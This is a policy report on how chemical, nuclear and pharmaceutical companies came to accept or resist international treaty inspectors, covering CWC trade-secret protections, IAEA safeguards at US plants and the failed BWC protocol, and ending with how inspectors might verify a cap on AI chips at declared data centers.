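If an OPCW inspector takes a company's secret without permission, the company can sue the United States as though an American official had taken it. The statute treats anything done under the treaty as an action by the American government for a public purpose, and it bars the government from claiming sovereign immunity, which normally protects it from lawsuits. This settles whether a foreign inspector's conduct counts as the government's own, at least for claims about lost property.

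The company must notify the State Department at least a year before it files a claim in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year, the department has to try to obtain a remedy through diplomacy or other means. The wait could be expensive for a small company if a rival has just started selling its best product.

In court, the company has the initial burden of proof and must present enough evidence to suggest that someone from the OPCW disclosed or took its information without authorization. If it succeeds, the government has to disprove the claim, which is fairly generous to companies. The company will rarely be able to prove how a secret leaked, so the judge may consider circumstantial evidence, including whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The judge must also consider how valuable the information was and whether others could already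 obtain it.

Congress meant to recover the money from those responsible. The United States must impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose actions led to a successful claim and on any foreign company that knowingly helped disclose the information. The sanctions include an asset freeze and a ban on loans from American banks. A foreign government that encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, although the president can waive these on national security grounds. An OPCW employee who willfully disclosed a secret also loses the right to enter the United States if the disclosure caused a financial loss and a court held the government liable. The entry ban also covers the employee's spouse and minor children.

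These threats might deter a foreign company that does business in America. They would do less to stop an intelligence service, which would try to keep the theft secret and would probably not sell the technology openly. The right to compensation has the same weakness, because a company can claim only for a loss it has noticed.

### The record since 2000

The OPCW carried out 100 inspections of American industry between May 2000 and November 2008, about one a month, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008). The bureau reported no loss of confidential business information. It also made 84 visits with the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the chemical industry to help sites prepare.

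This is encouraging evidence that hundreds of private companies can tolerate routine international inspections. However, it comes from the agency that runs the program, and "no reported loss" does not rule out undetected theft. It is also unclear how many companies refused consent or how often the government sought a warrant. The regular pace of inspections suggests that any refusals caused little trouble.

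The government should have better figures, because the law requires the president to send Congress a yearly report on the number of inspections, their cost to the government and to companies, any suspected industrial espionage, and every claim of a lost trade secret. The report has both a classified and a public version. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, a separate and more visible document, describes the bureau's work on export licenses, tariffs and penalties in detail, but its main text gives no count of chemical inspections.

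### Challenge inspections and the president's veto

Congress was much stricter about challenge inspections. Under the treaty, the United States may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. If the site's owner refuses, the government needs a criminal warrant, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), though Shiffrin had said only that it might need one.

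The government must give the judge the accusing state's evidence and anything else that suggests a violation. If the evidence is too weak, the law allows the inspection only with the owner's consent. Hersey and Ventura had predicted that judges would usually have to refuse permission.

Whether they were right remains untested, because no state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The treaty's members have repeatedly told the OPCW to be ready for one, and OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its preparations 28 years after the treaty took effect. Even the governments that suspected Syria most strongly did not request one. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria after a chemical attack in Douma, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead.

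The president can also deny any inspection, routine or not, of an American facility if he determines that it "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The treaty gives no general right to do this.

Supporters of arms control have complained that this power and the ban on sending samples abroad weakened the treaty. Other countries can copy both rules, as Pilon had warned they would do with warrants. If Russia or Iran refused to let samples leave the country, the United States would have little standing to object, and the OPCW might have to rely on a laboratory controlled by the government it was inspecting.

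A less noticeable exemption also reduced what inspectors could see. Companies do not have to declare a mixture, or accept a routine inspection of it, if it contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. A plant could therefore produce 1,000 tons of a mixture that was 79 percent Schedule 3 chemical without declaring it or accepting a routine inspection, even though the mixture would contain 790 tons of the chemical, almost four times the inspection threshold.

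Defenders of the law can answer part of this. The president may use his power only in ways consistent with eliminating chemical weapons, and analysts can still test samples at the plant or in an American laboratory. The exceptions also made the law easier for Congress to accept when critics were attacking the treaty as a threat to private property. The argument about samples is reasonable for routine visits, where inspectors mostly check a company's declaration. The defense of the president's power is less convincing, because even if no president ever uses it, every other member of the treaty knows that the United States has reserved the right to refuse.

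### How Britain handles entry

In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to provide information and give the OPCW access to their sites, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). An American owner, by contrast, can decline the first request and wait for a warrant. Britain also requires a license to make, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals.

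By the government's own account, the British approach has worked smoothly. In 2025 the OPCW completed five routine inspections in the United Kingdom without incident, three of them at industrial plants. One of the industrial inspections included laboratory analysis of samples. From 1997 to 2025, inspectors made 149 visits to British sites that handled Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals, an average of about five a year.

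Britain publishes these numbers every year, broken down by type of site and going back to 1997, so outsiders can follow the program without access to company secrets. Britain was also ready sooner than the United States, and inspectors made five visits to its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites in 1998, the year Congress passed the American law.

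## Attaching inspection to a licence: international safeguards at private nuclear plants

Hercules admitted Soviet monitors because the government was its main customer, and chemical companies admit inspectors under a law that lets officials get a warrant. Nuclear companies need a federal license to operate, and the rules attached to it require them to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked organization in Vienna.

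### Why the United States volunteered

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to open their nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors. The treaty did not require countries that already had nuclear weapons, including the United States, to accept inspections. In *Diversions and Alarms*, the journalist Ron Wolf (1982) recounts that Germany, Japan and Italy feared the expense of inspections would hurt their nuclear exports and help their American competitors.

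President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 that the United States would not ask any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself, except at sites important to national security, according to Hanks (2014), *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States*. Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The agreement that followed took effect on December 9, 1980. The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible plants, excluding any with direct national security significance. Congress has 60 days to review the list. The IAEA may then select plants from it but does not have to. The list had close to 300 entries by 2020, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants.

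The IAEA regularly inspects some of the plants it selects. Others only send design information and accounting reports, and inspectors visit them just to check that the plant matches its design.

### What the license requires

Under *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1980), Part 75 of the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a licensed company "shall allow" any IAEA inspection that the NRC has approved. The company can tell the NRC that a visit would unduly disrupt its work or that key staff will be away, but the inspection does not require its consent.

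When the IAEA selects a plant for full inspections, it holds meetings with the company, the NRC and other federal agencies. These lead to a facility agreement, which the IAEA calls a "facility attachment". It specifies where inspectors will measure material and which procedures the plant will follow. The company can help prepare it and comment on the text, but the agreement is between the United States and the IAEA. The NRC then amends the company's license to match. If the company objects, the NRC can impose the amendment by order.

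Licensing gives the government a stronger position with a nuclear company than it has with a chemical company. If a chemical manufacturer refuses entry, officials have to go to a judge, and the manufacturer can keep making chemicals in the meantime. A nuclear company that refuses violates the rules of the agency that licenses it to operate.

The rules also require the company to turn away anyone whose credentials the NRC has not confirmed. An NRC employee must accompany the inspectors at all times. Hanks, who worked for the NRC, warned that accompanying them all becomes very difficult during a large plant's annual inventory, when five or six inspectors may be doing different jobs.

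A company can ask the NRC not to send especially sensitive documents to the IAEA in Vienna. If the NRC agrees, inspectors can still read them at a location the NRC chooses. The company can also propose a separate accounting area around a secret step in its process, which is workable because of how the IAEA checks nuclear material.

The IAEA divides a plant into areas and tracks the uranium that enters and leaves each one. The amount that should be there is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and known losses. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200,000 kilograms, receives 500,000 and ships 490,000, with no known losses. It should have 210,000 kilograms left. If inspectors measure only 209,500, the missing 500 kilograms could be a measurement error or a theft. When a secret machine is in its own area, inspectors can compare the uranium going in with the uranium coming out without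 learning much about the machine.

### Inspectors at Exxon's fuel plant

Exxon Nuclear's plant near Richland, Washington, made fuel for 40 power reactors. It was the first American plant handling loose nuclear material, such as powders and liquids, that the IAEA selected for inspection. *Initial Experience Under IAEA safeguards* (Schneider, Herz and McGinnes, 1981), written by three company employees, describes the early work. The company completed a questionnaire about the plant's design, reported its opening inventory, prepared for an inspection to verify that report, and planned for talks on the facility agreement. Later it shipped samples to the IAEA, reported inventory changes on new forms, and gave advance notice of certain shipments.

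The IAEA inspected the plant 12 times between March 1981 and November 1983 and verified the physical inventory in three of those inspections, according to Exxon Nuclear's final report, *Documentation and analysis of IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards implementation*.

Wolf described a three-day inspection in December 1981. Instruments had arrived from Vienna earlier in the week, and Dick Schneider, a chemist at the plant, checked that there was enough liquid nitrogen to run the inspectors' radiation counter. The two inspectors, one Spanish and one Greek, came to audit the inventory records and to sample, weigh and measure a small part of the plant's 200,000 kilograms of uranium. They wanted to know whether the company's total was accurate to within 2,000 kilograms. Reactor fuel in that smaller amount contains enough fissionable uranium for a weapon, although extracting it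 would be difficult.

The IAEA did not publish its findings. Schneider and his supervisor, Roy Nilson, said the inspectors' measurements were very close to the company's own.

Nilson thought the cost of complying might eventually fall to 0.15 percent of the cost of making the fuel. Some European suppliers complained that safeguards added as much as 10 percent to their production costs. Both sources had a stake in the issue, since Nilson was promoting methods his plant had helped develop and the Europeans wanted fewer inspections. But Exxon Nuclear called the inspections "not overly burdensome" in its final report, and a company that had hosted 12 of them had little reason to hide a heavy cost.

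The paperwork is modest too. PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* cites an NRC estimate of 3,234 hours a year across about 10 organizations, an average of about eight weeks of one employee's time per organization.

The IAEA never tried to inspect every eligible plant. In the early 1980s it also inspected two nuclear power plants, Trojan in Oregon and Rancho Seco in California, which it chose partly because they were fairly close to Richland. By 1986 it was rotating its inspections every two years because it had limited staff and money for inspections in countries with nuclear weapons, according to *Safeguards implementation at US facilities during 1986 and 1987*.

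Hanks counted 13 licensed plants that the IAEA inspected between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects that diluted weapons-usable uranium. The NRC's page gives 12. According to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, the IAEA has made more than 700 inspections at about 20 American facilities, including government sites, since 1981.

In December 2020 the only American site under regular inspection was a government storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina. Four private plants sent reports but did not host regular inspections. One was Framatome's fuel plant in Richland, apparently the one Exxon once ran.

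### Sites without a nuclear license

Under ordinary safeguards, the IAEA checks the nuclear material a country has declared. The Additional Protocol, which the United States signed in June 1998, also covers related research, manufacturing and mining, and lets the IAEA check whether a declaration is complete. A company that makes zirconium tubes, nuclear-grade graphite or parts for uranium centrifuges may therefore have to report its work, even if it holds no nuclear license.

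The Protocol's term for a visit to check these reports is "complementary access". Inspectors can look around, take photographs, measure radiation, and examine production and shipping records. They can also take environmental samples if the American government authorizes it.

The government had no license to amend at an unlicensed site, so it needed another legal basis for entry. The 2006 implementing law, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, largely copies the consent-and-warrant scheme Congress wrote for chemical plants in 1998, with the same daily penalty for blocking an authorized visit.

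If another country alleges a breach at an American chemical site and the owner refuses entry, the government needs a criminal warrant. Under the 2006 nuclear law, officials can get an administrative warrant by showing either that they used neutral criteria to select the site or that they have probable cause to believe its report is wrong. The second option still requires specific evidence, but the procedure is the same in both cases.

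There is also an exception for visits at two hours' notice or less, because inspectors already at a nuclear site may ask to see another building there. The government can let them in without consent or a warrant, "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment", so the courts would have to decide whether such entry is constitutional. *Patel* has since made the answer less certain, because the majority's short list of closely regulated industries did not include nuclear plants, though the government could point to the dangers of nuclear material.

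The law does not repeat the 1998 chemical law's ban on contract waivers; its table of contents in the U.S. Code lists no equivalent. The Pentagon could therefore ask a supplier of nuclear parts to accept IAEA visits in its contract, within the limits of the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. The table also lists no special procedure for claiming compensation if an inspector leaks a trade secret, so a company would have to rely on ordinary takings law, without the easier burden of proof that chemical companies have.

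The NRC's rules require licensed companies to allow complementary access as well, but the 2006 law lets any owner withhold consent. A statute outranks a regulation, so a licensed company could probably insist on a warrant, though its managers might not want to annoy the agency that controls its license. President George W. Bush's 2008 order on carrying out the law authorized the Commerce Department to obtain warrants for sites under its rules, but did not mention warrants for NRC sites. This suggests that officials expected any refusals to come mainly from companies without a nuclear license.

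### The Pentagon's notice clause

Some companies with reportable nuclear work also have secret defense projects nearby. To cover them, the Pentagon added a clause to its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), in January 2009. The clause goes into contracts for research or major weapons programs that involve fissionable or other radioactive source materials, or technology directly related to nuclear power.

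The DFARS clause *Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD* (2009) requires a contractor that has to report any activity under the Protocol to immediately notify the Pentagon official in charge of its program. The contractor must state where its current or past defense work is located and whether an IAEA visit could reveal it. The Pentagon then decides whether to keep inspectors out on national security grounds or to assess how the site could admit them safely. It must give at least 30 days' notice of an assessment, and the contractor must let the Pentagon's assessors in.

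If the Pentagon decides to exclude the IAEA, the contractor "shall not grant access". Otherwise the contractor must use managed access to protect the defense program. It cannot delay its reports to the Commerce Department or the NRC while it waits for the Pentagon's decision. It must also include the same terms in any subcontract that the Protocol affects.

The clause therefore gives IAEA inspectors no right of entry. Their access still depends on the NRC's rules, or on consent or a warrant under the 2006 law. The clause can even block access that the company would have given freely. The Vandenberg contract paid a company to help with a treaty's exhibitions, while this clause ensures that the government learns of a possible visit in time to protect its secrets.

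A contractor that accepts the clause agrees in advance to let Pentagon assessors onto its property for a purpose connected to the Protocol. A ban on waivers like the one in the chemical law could have given the contractor grounds to object, but there is none here.

Companies seem not to have minded the proposal, as the Pentagon received no comments on it, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; U.S.-International Atomic Energy Agency Additional Protocol* (2009). A later notice in the Federal Register estimated that contractors would send about ten notifications a year, each taking an hour. DFARS's *Contract clause* still required the terms in May 2026.

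### Why nuclear companies put up little resistance

Before the IAEA arrived, nuclear companies already needed federal licenses and had to account for their uranium to the NRC, so international safeguards mostly added a second audit of similar records. Hanks wrote that a selected plant generally follows its usual reporting procedure and adds the IAEA's codes. The change is greater at an enrichment plant, which has to divide its accounts into different areas for the IAEA. An AI developer has no comparable federal license for the government to amend.

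Counting material also puts fewer secrets at risk than studying how a product works. An inspector can weigh a container of uranium powder without learning how the company made it. Enrichment plants are harder to inspect because the centrifuges themselves are sensitive. In 2014, the IAEA was still debating how to inspect a new plant of this kind in a country with nuclear weapons.

The government can also keep the IAEA away from the most sensitive sites. Congress stated in the 2006 law that the United States would neither declare nor open any location of direct national security significance. This excludes the sites where a visit would cause the most alarm and spares their owners a dispute with the Pentagon.

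American companies had little reason to call the inspections unfair, because by 1982 the IAEA was monitoring 737 installations in 50 countries, including plants owned by their foreign competitors.

But the lack of resistance is partly because the IAEA has asked for so little. Most eligible plants have never hosted a regular inspection. The record at Richland shows that a private plant can work with international inspectors, but the industry might have fought harder over the cost if inspectors had come to every site.

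### Are the inspections only symbolic?

Critics can fairly question the purpose of the IAEA's inspections at Richland. The government's nearby Hanford reactor had made plutonium for thousands of American warheads, so a little uranium missing from Exxon's plant would have made no difference to whether the United States had the bomb. Wolf accepted that the inspections prevented no proliferation, and noted that inspecting the whole American industry would take scarce staff away from countries where the IAEA was needed more.

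Outsiders also have little way to judge how much the IAEA inspects. It does not publish the number of inspections it makes in countries with nuclear weapons, according to Hiroshima for Peace, which lists only one American site under safeguards in 2019.

Supporters reply that inspections were never meant to catch the United States cheating. Johnson made his offer to persuade industrial countries that they would not carry a burden their American rivals avoided, and Congress hoped in 2006 that the American example would encourage others to accept the Additional Protocol. The IAEA has also used American plants to test its methods. Case and Sanders wrote in *Technology Development for the US/DOE CRWMS* that the agency generally chose sites where it could try new or advanced techniques. At Richland it learned to check a plant that handled loose material and kept computerized accounts, and it adopted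 some of Exxon's cheaper methods.

The practical benefits are real, but the argument about equal treatment weakened as soon as the IAEA limited its American inspections to a few plants. In response, some Europeans suggested that they would like fewer inspections too.

The critics are right that these visits reveal almost nothing about American compliance, because the United States has promised very little that the IAEA could catch it breaking. For the same reason, other countries can easily accept its right to exclude sites. If a treaty limited what the United States could build, its rivals would have far more reason to demand access to the sites it now excludes.

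## Securing an industry's support: chemical makers and drug companies compared

Nuclear companies tolerated international inspectors, but American chemical makers spent almost two decades working for a treaty that would bring inspectors into their plants. The drug industry supported that treaty too. But when governments tried to set up similar inspections for biological weapons, drug companies opposed routine visits to their plants, and in 2001 the United States rejected the whole plan.

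### Why chemical makers wanted a treaty

The chemical industry had once opposed a ban on chemical weapons. Some American companies that made poison gas during the First World War later lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use in war. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces the industry's change of position to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange had convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image.

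The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90 percent of American production capacity, began supporting a global ban in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also preferred helping to write the treaty to having one imposed on them, and they thought opposing a ban would look terrible. These reasons didn't make inspections welcome, so the association also worked to limit the burden of inspections on its members.

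The industry later gained a commercial reason to support the treaty as well. Countries in the CWC may sell Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, only to other members. Three years after the treaty took effect, the same rule would apply to Schedule 2. American companies would therefore have lost foreign customers if the United States had stayed out. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, warned in a letter that the industry could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. He put the industry's total export sales at $60 billion, so the loss he warned of was less than 2 percent of exports.

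Companies also hoped that Washington would relax its own export controls for countries that joined and obeyed the treaty, though the Office of Technology Assessment expected this to take years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a similar incentive for AI, under which advanced chips would go only to countries that regulate AI under international supervision.

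### A hand in the drafting

In October 1987 the CMA's board committed the association to working for the treaty. Senior executives from ten large companies met regularly with American officials to discuss the negotiations in Geneva. In September 1989 diplomats met chemical makers from around the world at a conference in Canberra, and an international industry group then began advising the negotiators in Geneva. Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's working group, said the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about the treaty's technical requirements.

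Some of the treaty's protections for companies came from the industry's requests. For example, a plant can ask inspectors to analyze all samples on site and test only for chemicals that the treaty covers.

In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed expanding inspections to any plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients, with plants chosen at random. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made chemicals with both civilian and military uses, most of them in Western countries. Under the industry's plan, each plant would have only a small chance of a visit, and foreign competitors would share the burden. In return, the industry wanted procedures that protected legitimate business.

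The American government at first liked the companies' proposal to inspect more plants. It pushed for a narrower rule after realizing that inspectors might also visit sensitive military sites that made or stored the same chemicals. On this point, the companies were more willing to open their sites than the government negotiating for them. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule, to protect their young chemical industries. The negotiators extended inspections to more plants, but fewer than the companies had suggested.

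### What the trial inspections showed

Governments tested the draft rules at real plants while still negotiating them. In June 1989 the United Nations published *National trial inspections*, a final report on one set of these trials. The Soviet Union tried inspections at its own chemical plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline*. West Germany rehearsed a challenge inspection and described it in *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990).

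At the second American trial, the host company installed a locked container for the drawings and documents that inspectors would need on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures left the plant. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended this as an arrangement other companies could make with the OPCW.

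The third American trial, at a Monsanto agricultural chemicals plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested how much a spy could learn from an inspection. A Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant joined the inspection team with instructions to collect as much valuable information as he could. He spent two and a half days looking at the equipment and going through the plant's records, and worked out enough about the process to save a competitor significant time and money.

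The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues. A real spy would also have to get onto the team visiting the right plant. A rival company would probably find it easier to bribe an employee. Even so, the trial showed that covering the machinery is not enough if inspectors can read the production records. The office suggested that companies keep separate records for the chemicals the treaty covers, so inspectors would have less reason to open the rest.

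The industry kept supporting the treaty after the Monsanto result. Webber told the Senate in April 1997 that companies had put the inspection rules through "live-fire tests over and over again", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. The trials probably helped keep that support, because managers could see how a visit might hurt their companies and ask for changes before the rules were final.

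### How much the endorsement counted in the Senate

By 1997 the CMA had allies in the trade associations for smaller chemical makers, drug companies and biotechnology firms, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. But the Senate's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists Wayne Spears, the owner of a manufacturing company in California, and Kevin Kearns, the president of a business council, among the treaty's opponents who testified.

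Many Republican senators and their aides were unmoved by the industry's support. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) recounts that aides to Senators Jesse Helms and Trent Lott called industry representatives to a meeting in July 1996 and lectured them for an hour on how the treaty would hurt their businesses. By late August, some Republican aides were refusing to meet the industry's lobbyists at all. The White House withdrew the treaty in September because it did not have the votes. In March 1997, a Chemical Manufacturers Association executive said senators still acted surprised when he told them the industry supported the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

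The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, with Republicans voting 29 to 26 in favor. Approval required two-thirds, so the treaty would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted no. An industry that employed people in every state could plausibly have persuaded that many. The companies' support was therefore probably necessary.

But the industry's support was not enough, since it had been just as strong in September 1996. By April the treaty was five days from taking effect with or without the United States, and President Clinton had begun to campaign for it in earnest. He had also agreed to 28 conditions, including the ban on sending samples abroad, which Krepon and colleagues attribute more to White House staff than to Republican demands. Smithson and Parachini had worked for ratification, so they may be harsh on the treaty's opponents, but they also criticize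 Clinton's handling of it.

### Why drug companies objected

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no way to check compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would provide one. Countries would declare the plants that could be used to make biological weapons. Inspectors could investigate evidence of a breach if a council of member states voted for it. They could also visit declared plants without an accusation, either as a general check or to clear up questions about a declaration.

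The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, accepted the declarations and the investigations but opposed the visits. It set out this position in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), an unusual joint article with the Federation of American Scientists, which considered the visits essential. An investigation, unlike a routine visit, would need evidence and a vote, so an innocent company could reasonably expect never to face one.

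Drug companies' greatest fear was losing their secrets. According to a 1999 bill in Congress, a single strain of bacteria could represent "a large proportion of a company's investment" and losing it could cost billions of dollars. Bacteria reproduce, so a thief needs only a few cells. Drug companies also had more money at stake in each product than most chemical makers. The Office of Technology Assessment put the average cost of a new drug in the 1980s at about $194 million after tax, in 1990 dollars, and the cost of developing and testing a new pesticide at $25 million.

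The industry also doubted that visits would catch anyone. A company can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Lisa Seachrist of the trade publication BioWorld reported that, according to industry officials, a guilty plant with plenty of notice could flush its equipment with bleach. The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* argued that medical research and weapons research often differ only in what the researchers intend. A chemical inspector can test a sample for an ingredient of nerve gas, but if a biological inspector finds a dangerous germ, the company may be using it to develop a vaccine.

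This made the third objection, false accusation, more serious. If a visit cannot prove guilt, it cannot clear a company either, and the company might remain under suspicion indefinitely. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* reports that PhRMA insisted on "due process and the presumption of innocence" and feared unwarranted damage to companies' reputations. Chemical makers had hoped that a treaty would repair their public image, while drug companies saw it mainly as a risk to theirs.

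Supporters of the visits had a good answer to the point about bleach. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director at the CIA, who argued that a government would ideally hide a weapons program inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If inspectors might visit that plant, the government would have to build a secret site, which would be harder to run and riskier to hide. Visits could therefore be useful even if inspectors found nothing. But this gives a drug company little reason to accept them, since it would bear the risk to its secrets while everyone shared the benefit.

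Drug companies did accept foreign inspectors when they had something to gain, such as access to the British market. By 1993 British officials were periodically inspecting American plants that made certain sterile drugs for sale in Britain. The companies got one to two months' notice and paid for the inspections, and the officials could not release any information without the companies' permission.

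PhRMA also named terms on which it would cooperate with the BWC protocol. It wanted each plant's managers, rather than government officials, to decide what inspectors could see, and it wanted companies to approve any declaration about their plants and to comment on proposed inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists supported all these terms. Companies that handle chemicals got less control under the 1998 law, which lets the leader of the government's escort team settle disputes over what inspectors can see.

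More trials might have narrowed the remaining disagreement. Britain and several other countries held practice visits at some of their biological plants in the 1990s, with mostly encouraging results. The 1999 bill called for trials at American companies both during and after the negotiations. But in November 2004, more than three years after the United States had rejected the protocol, a group of American drug industry experts was still planning trial inspections with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. According to CSIS (2004), earlier groups of industry experts had disputed the common view that effective monitoring must expose trade secrets, so PhRMA's position was not the only one within the industry.

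### Was the industry to blame for the failure?

On July 25, 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the biological weapons protocol. He said it would not help verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The Acronym Institute reported that about fifty countries had just spoken in favor of finishing the talks. The negotiations collapsed that summer.

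Mahley's reasons closely resembled the industry's, so the companies' complaints probably made it easier for the government to say no. But the United States rejected the whole idea of a binding protocol, including the declarations and investigations that PhRMA had accepted. If trade secrets had been the main problem, the government could have offered to keep those two parts and drop the visits PhRMA disliked.

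The government later proposed that visits to suspicious sites be voluntary, according to the Arms Control Association. PhRMA had been willing to accept mandatory investigations at such sites, so the government ended up more opposed to inspections than the drug industry was.

The government also had secrets to protect, including some of its work on defenses against germ weapons. In the earlier chemical negotiations, American diplomats often stressed companies' trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that protecting national security information was a much greater problem. Some developing countries also wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment and materials, but the United States wanted to keep the controls.

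The drug industry therefore deserves some of the blame for the protocol's failure, but probably not most of it. Its opposition gave the government a respectable reason to refuse and left the protocol without the business support that had helped the CWC through the Senate. Even if the industry had been friendlier, the government might still have rejected the protocol in 2001.

### Conditions under which companies accepted inspectors

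The chemical and drug industries differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The missile and nuclear cases help separate the possible causes.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors check something narrow | Large rocket motors at Magna, listed chemicals, and uranium; drug companies objected when inspectors would have had no such clear target | None in these cases | Several cases |
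| Companies help to draft the rules early | Chemical makers shaped the CWC's inspections | Hercules cooperated without any known part in the drafting | One case |
| Companies gain business if their country joins | Chemical makers wanted to protect their exports | Nuclear fuel plants accepted inspectors without a comparable gain | One case |
| The government pays for costs or losses | The Pentagon reimbursed Convair; chemical companies can claim for stolen secrets | Nuclear companies have no special claims procedure | Two cases, but for different kinds of loss |
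| Competitors face the same inspections | Chemical makers asked for wider coverage; foreign nuclear companies complained about exempt American rivals | None in these cases | Two cases |

The evidence is strongest for the condition that inspections have a narrow object, which is also the one governments can do least about. Negotiators can limit what inspectors look at, but they cannot change the fact that a vaccine plant looks like a weapons plant.

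It is harder to tell whether helping to draft the rules won chemical makers' support for a ban. They supported one in 1978, long before they helped write the detailed rules, so their support may have earned them a place in the negotiations. Their work in Geneva still seems important for keeping that support, because it gave them protections that their trade associations could show to members.

Commercial gain and compensation probably also helped to keep the industry's support rather than win it. Trade was not among the CMA's original reasons for support, and Congress did not let companies claim compensation for stolen secrets until 1998, a year after the Senate vote. The industry had been asking for a claims process since at least 1993, so the prospect of one may have reassured it. A government that wants companies' early support could promise compensation before it signs a treaty.

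Equal treatment matters between companies in the same country as well as between countries. Defense contractors expected the government to reimburse them for preparing for chemical inspections, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that companies without government contracts would object strongly if they had to pay for their own preparations. A government that reimburses only its contractors may therefore lose the cooperation of their competitors.

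## Deciding what inspectors would need to see at an AI developer

The monitors in Magna could do most of their work with a tape measure because a rocket stage had to leave the plant by road in a large vehicle. An AI developer's most valuable product is a file, which an employee can send to another country over a network, so inspectors would need to look at something other than outgoing shipments. The drug companies' objections to the biological weapons protocol suggest that companies would accept inspections only if what inspectors could see was narrowly limited.

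### What there is to inspect

A developer makes a model by training it. In the most common method, a program repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone who copies the weights has most of what the developer paid for. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with about 400 billion weights of four bits each. That comes to about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

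The equipment is much harder to hide. Developers train their largest models on thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic that training requires. The chips sit in data centers, buildings with enough power and cooling to run them. The same chips can also run a finished model for customers, which engineers call inference, and a visitor walking past could not tell whether they were doing that or training.

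| What inspectors check | How they can check it | How it could get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket motor stage | Measure it at the gate | With difficulty, because it needs a large vehicle |
| Uranium | Weigh what goes in and out | A small theft can look like a measurement error |
| AI chips | Count them where they run | Someone can carry them to an undeclared site |
| Training run | Compare records with the chips' working hours | A developer can split it among several sites |
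| Finished model | Test it, then confirm that the company releases the same one | A copy can leave over a network |

### A cap on chips at declared sites

Suppose two states promised to keep no more than an agreed number of AI chips, all of them in declared data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check this with existing technology. Each state would declare its sites and keep a register of its chips. Inspectors would visit the sites, look for a random sample of the registered chips, and install cameras to show whether anyone later moved the chips.

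The sample can be small. If a company has secretly removed 5 percent of its registered chips, each random check has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 60 checks all find nothing is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. That chance is about the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

But checking a sample of the registered chips would reveal missing ones, whereas a state that broke the cap would have extra ones. Inspectors would therefore also have to look in rooms that the register leaves out. A size rule like Magna's would hardly limit where they could look, because an AI chip fits in a cupboard. A rule based on power and cooling would work better, since chips in a cupboard cannot train a large model.

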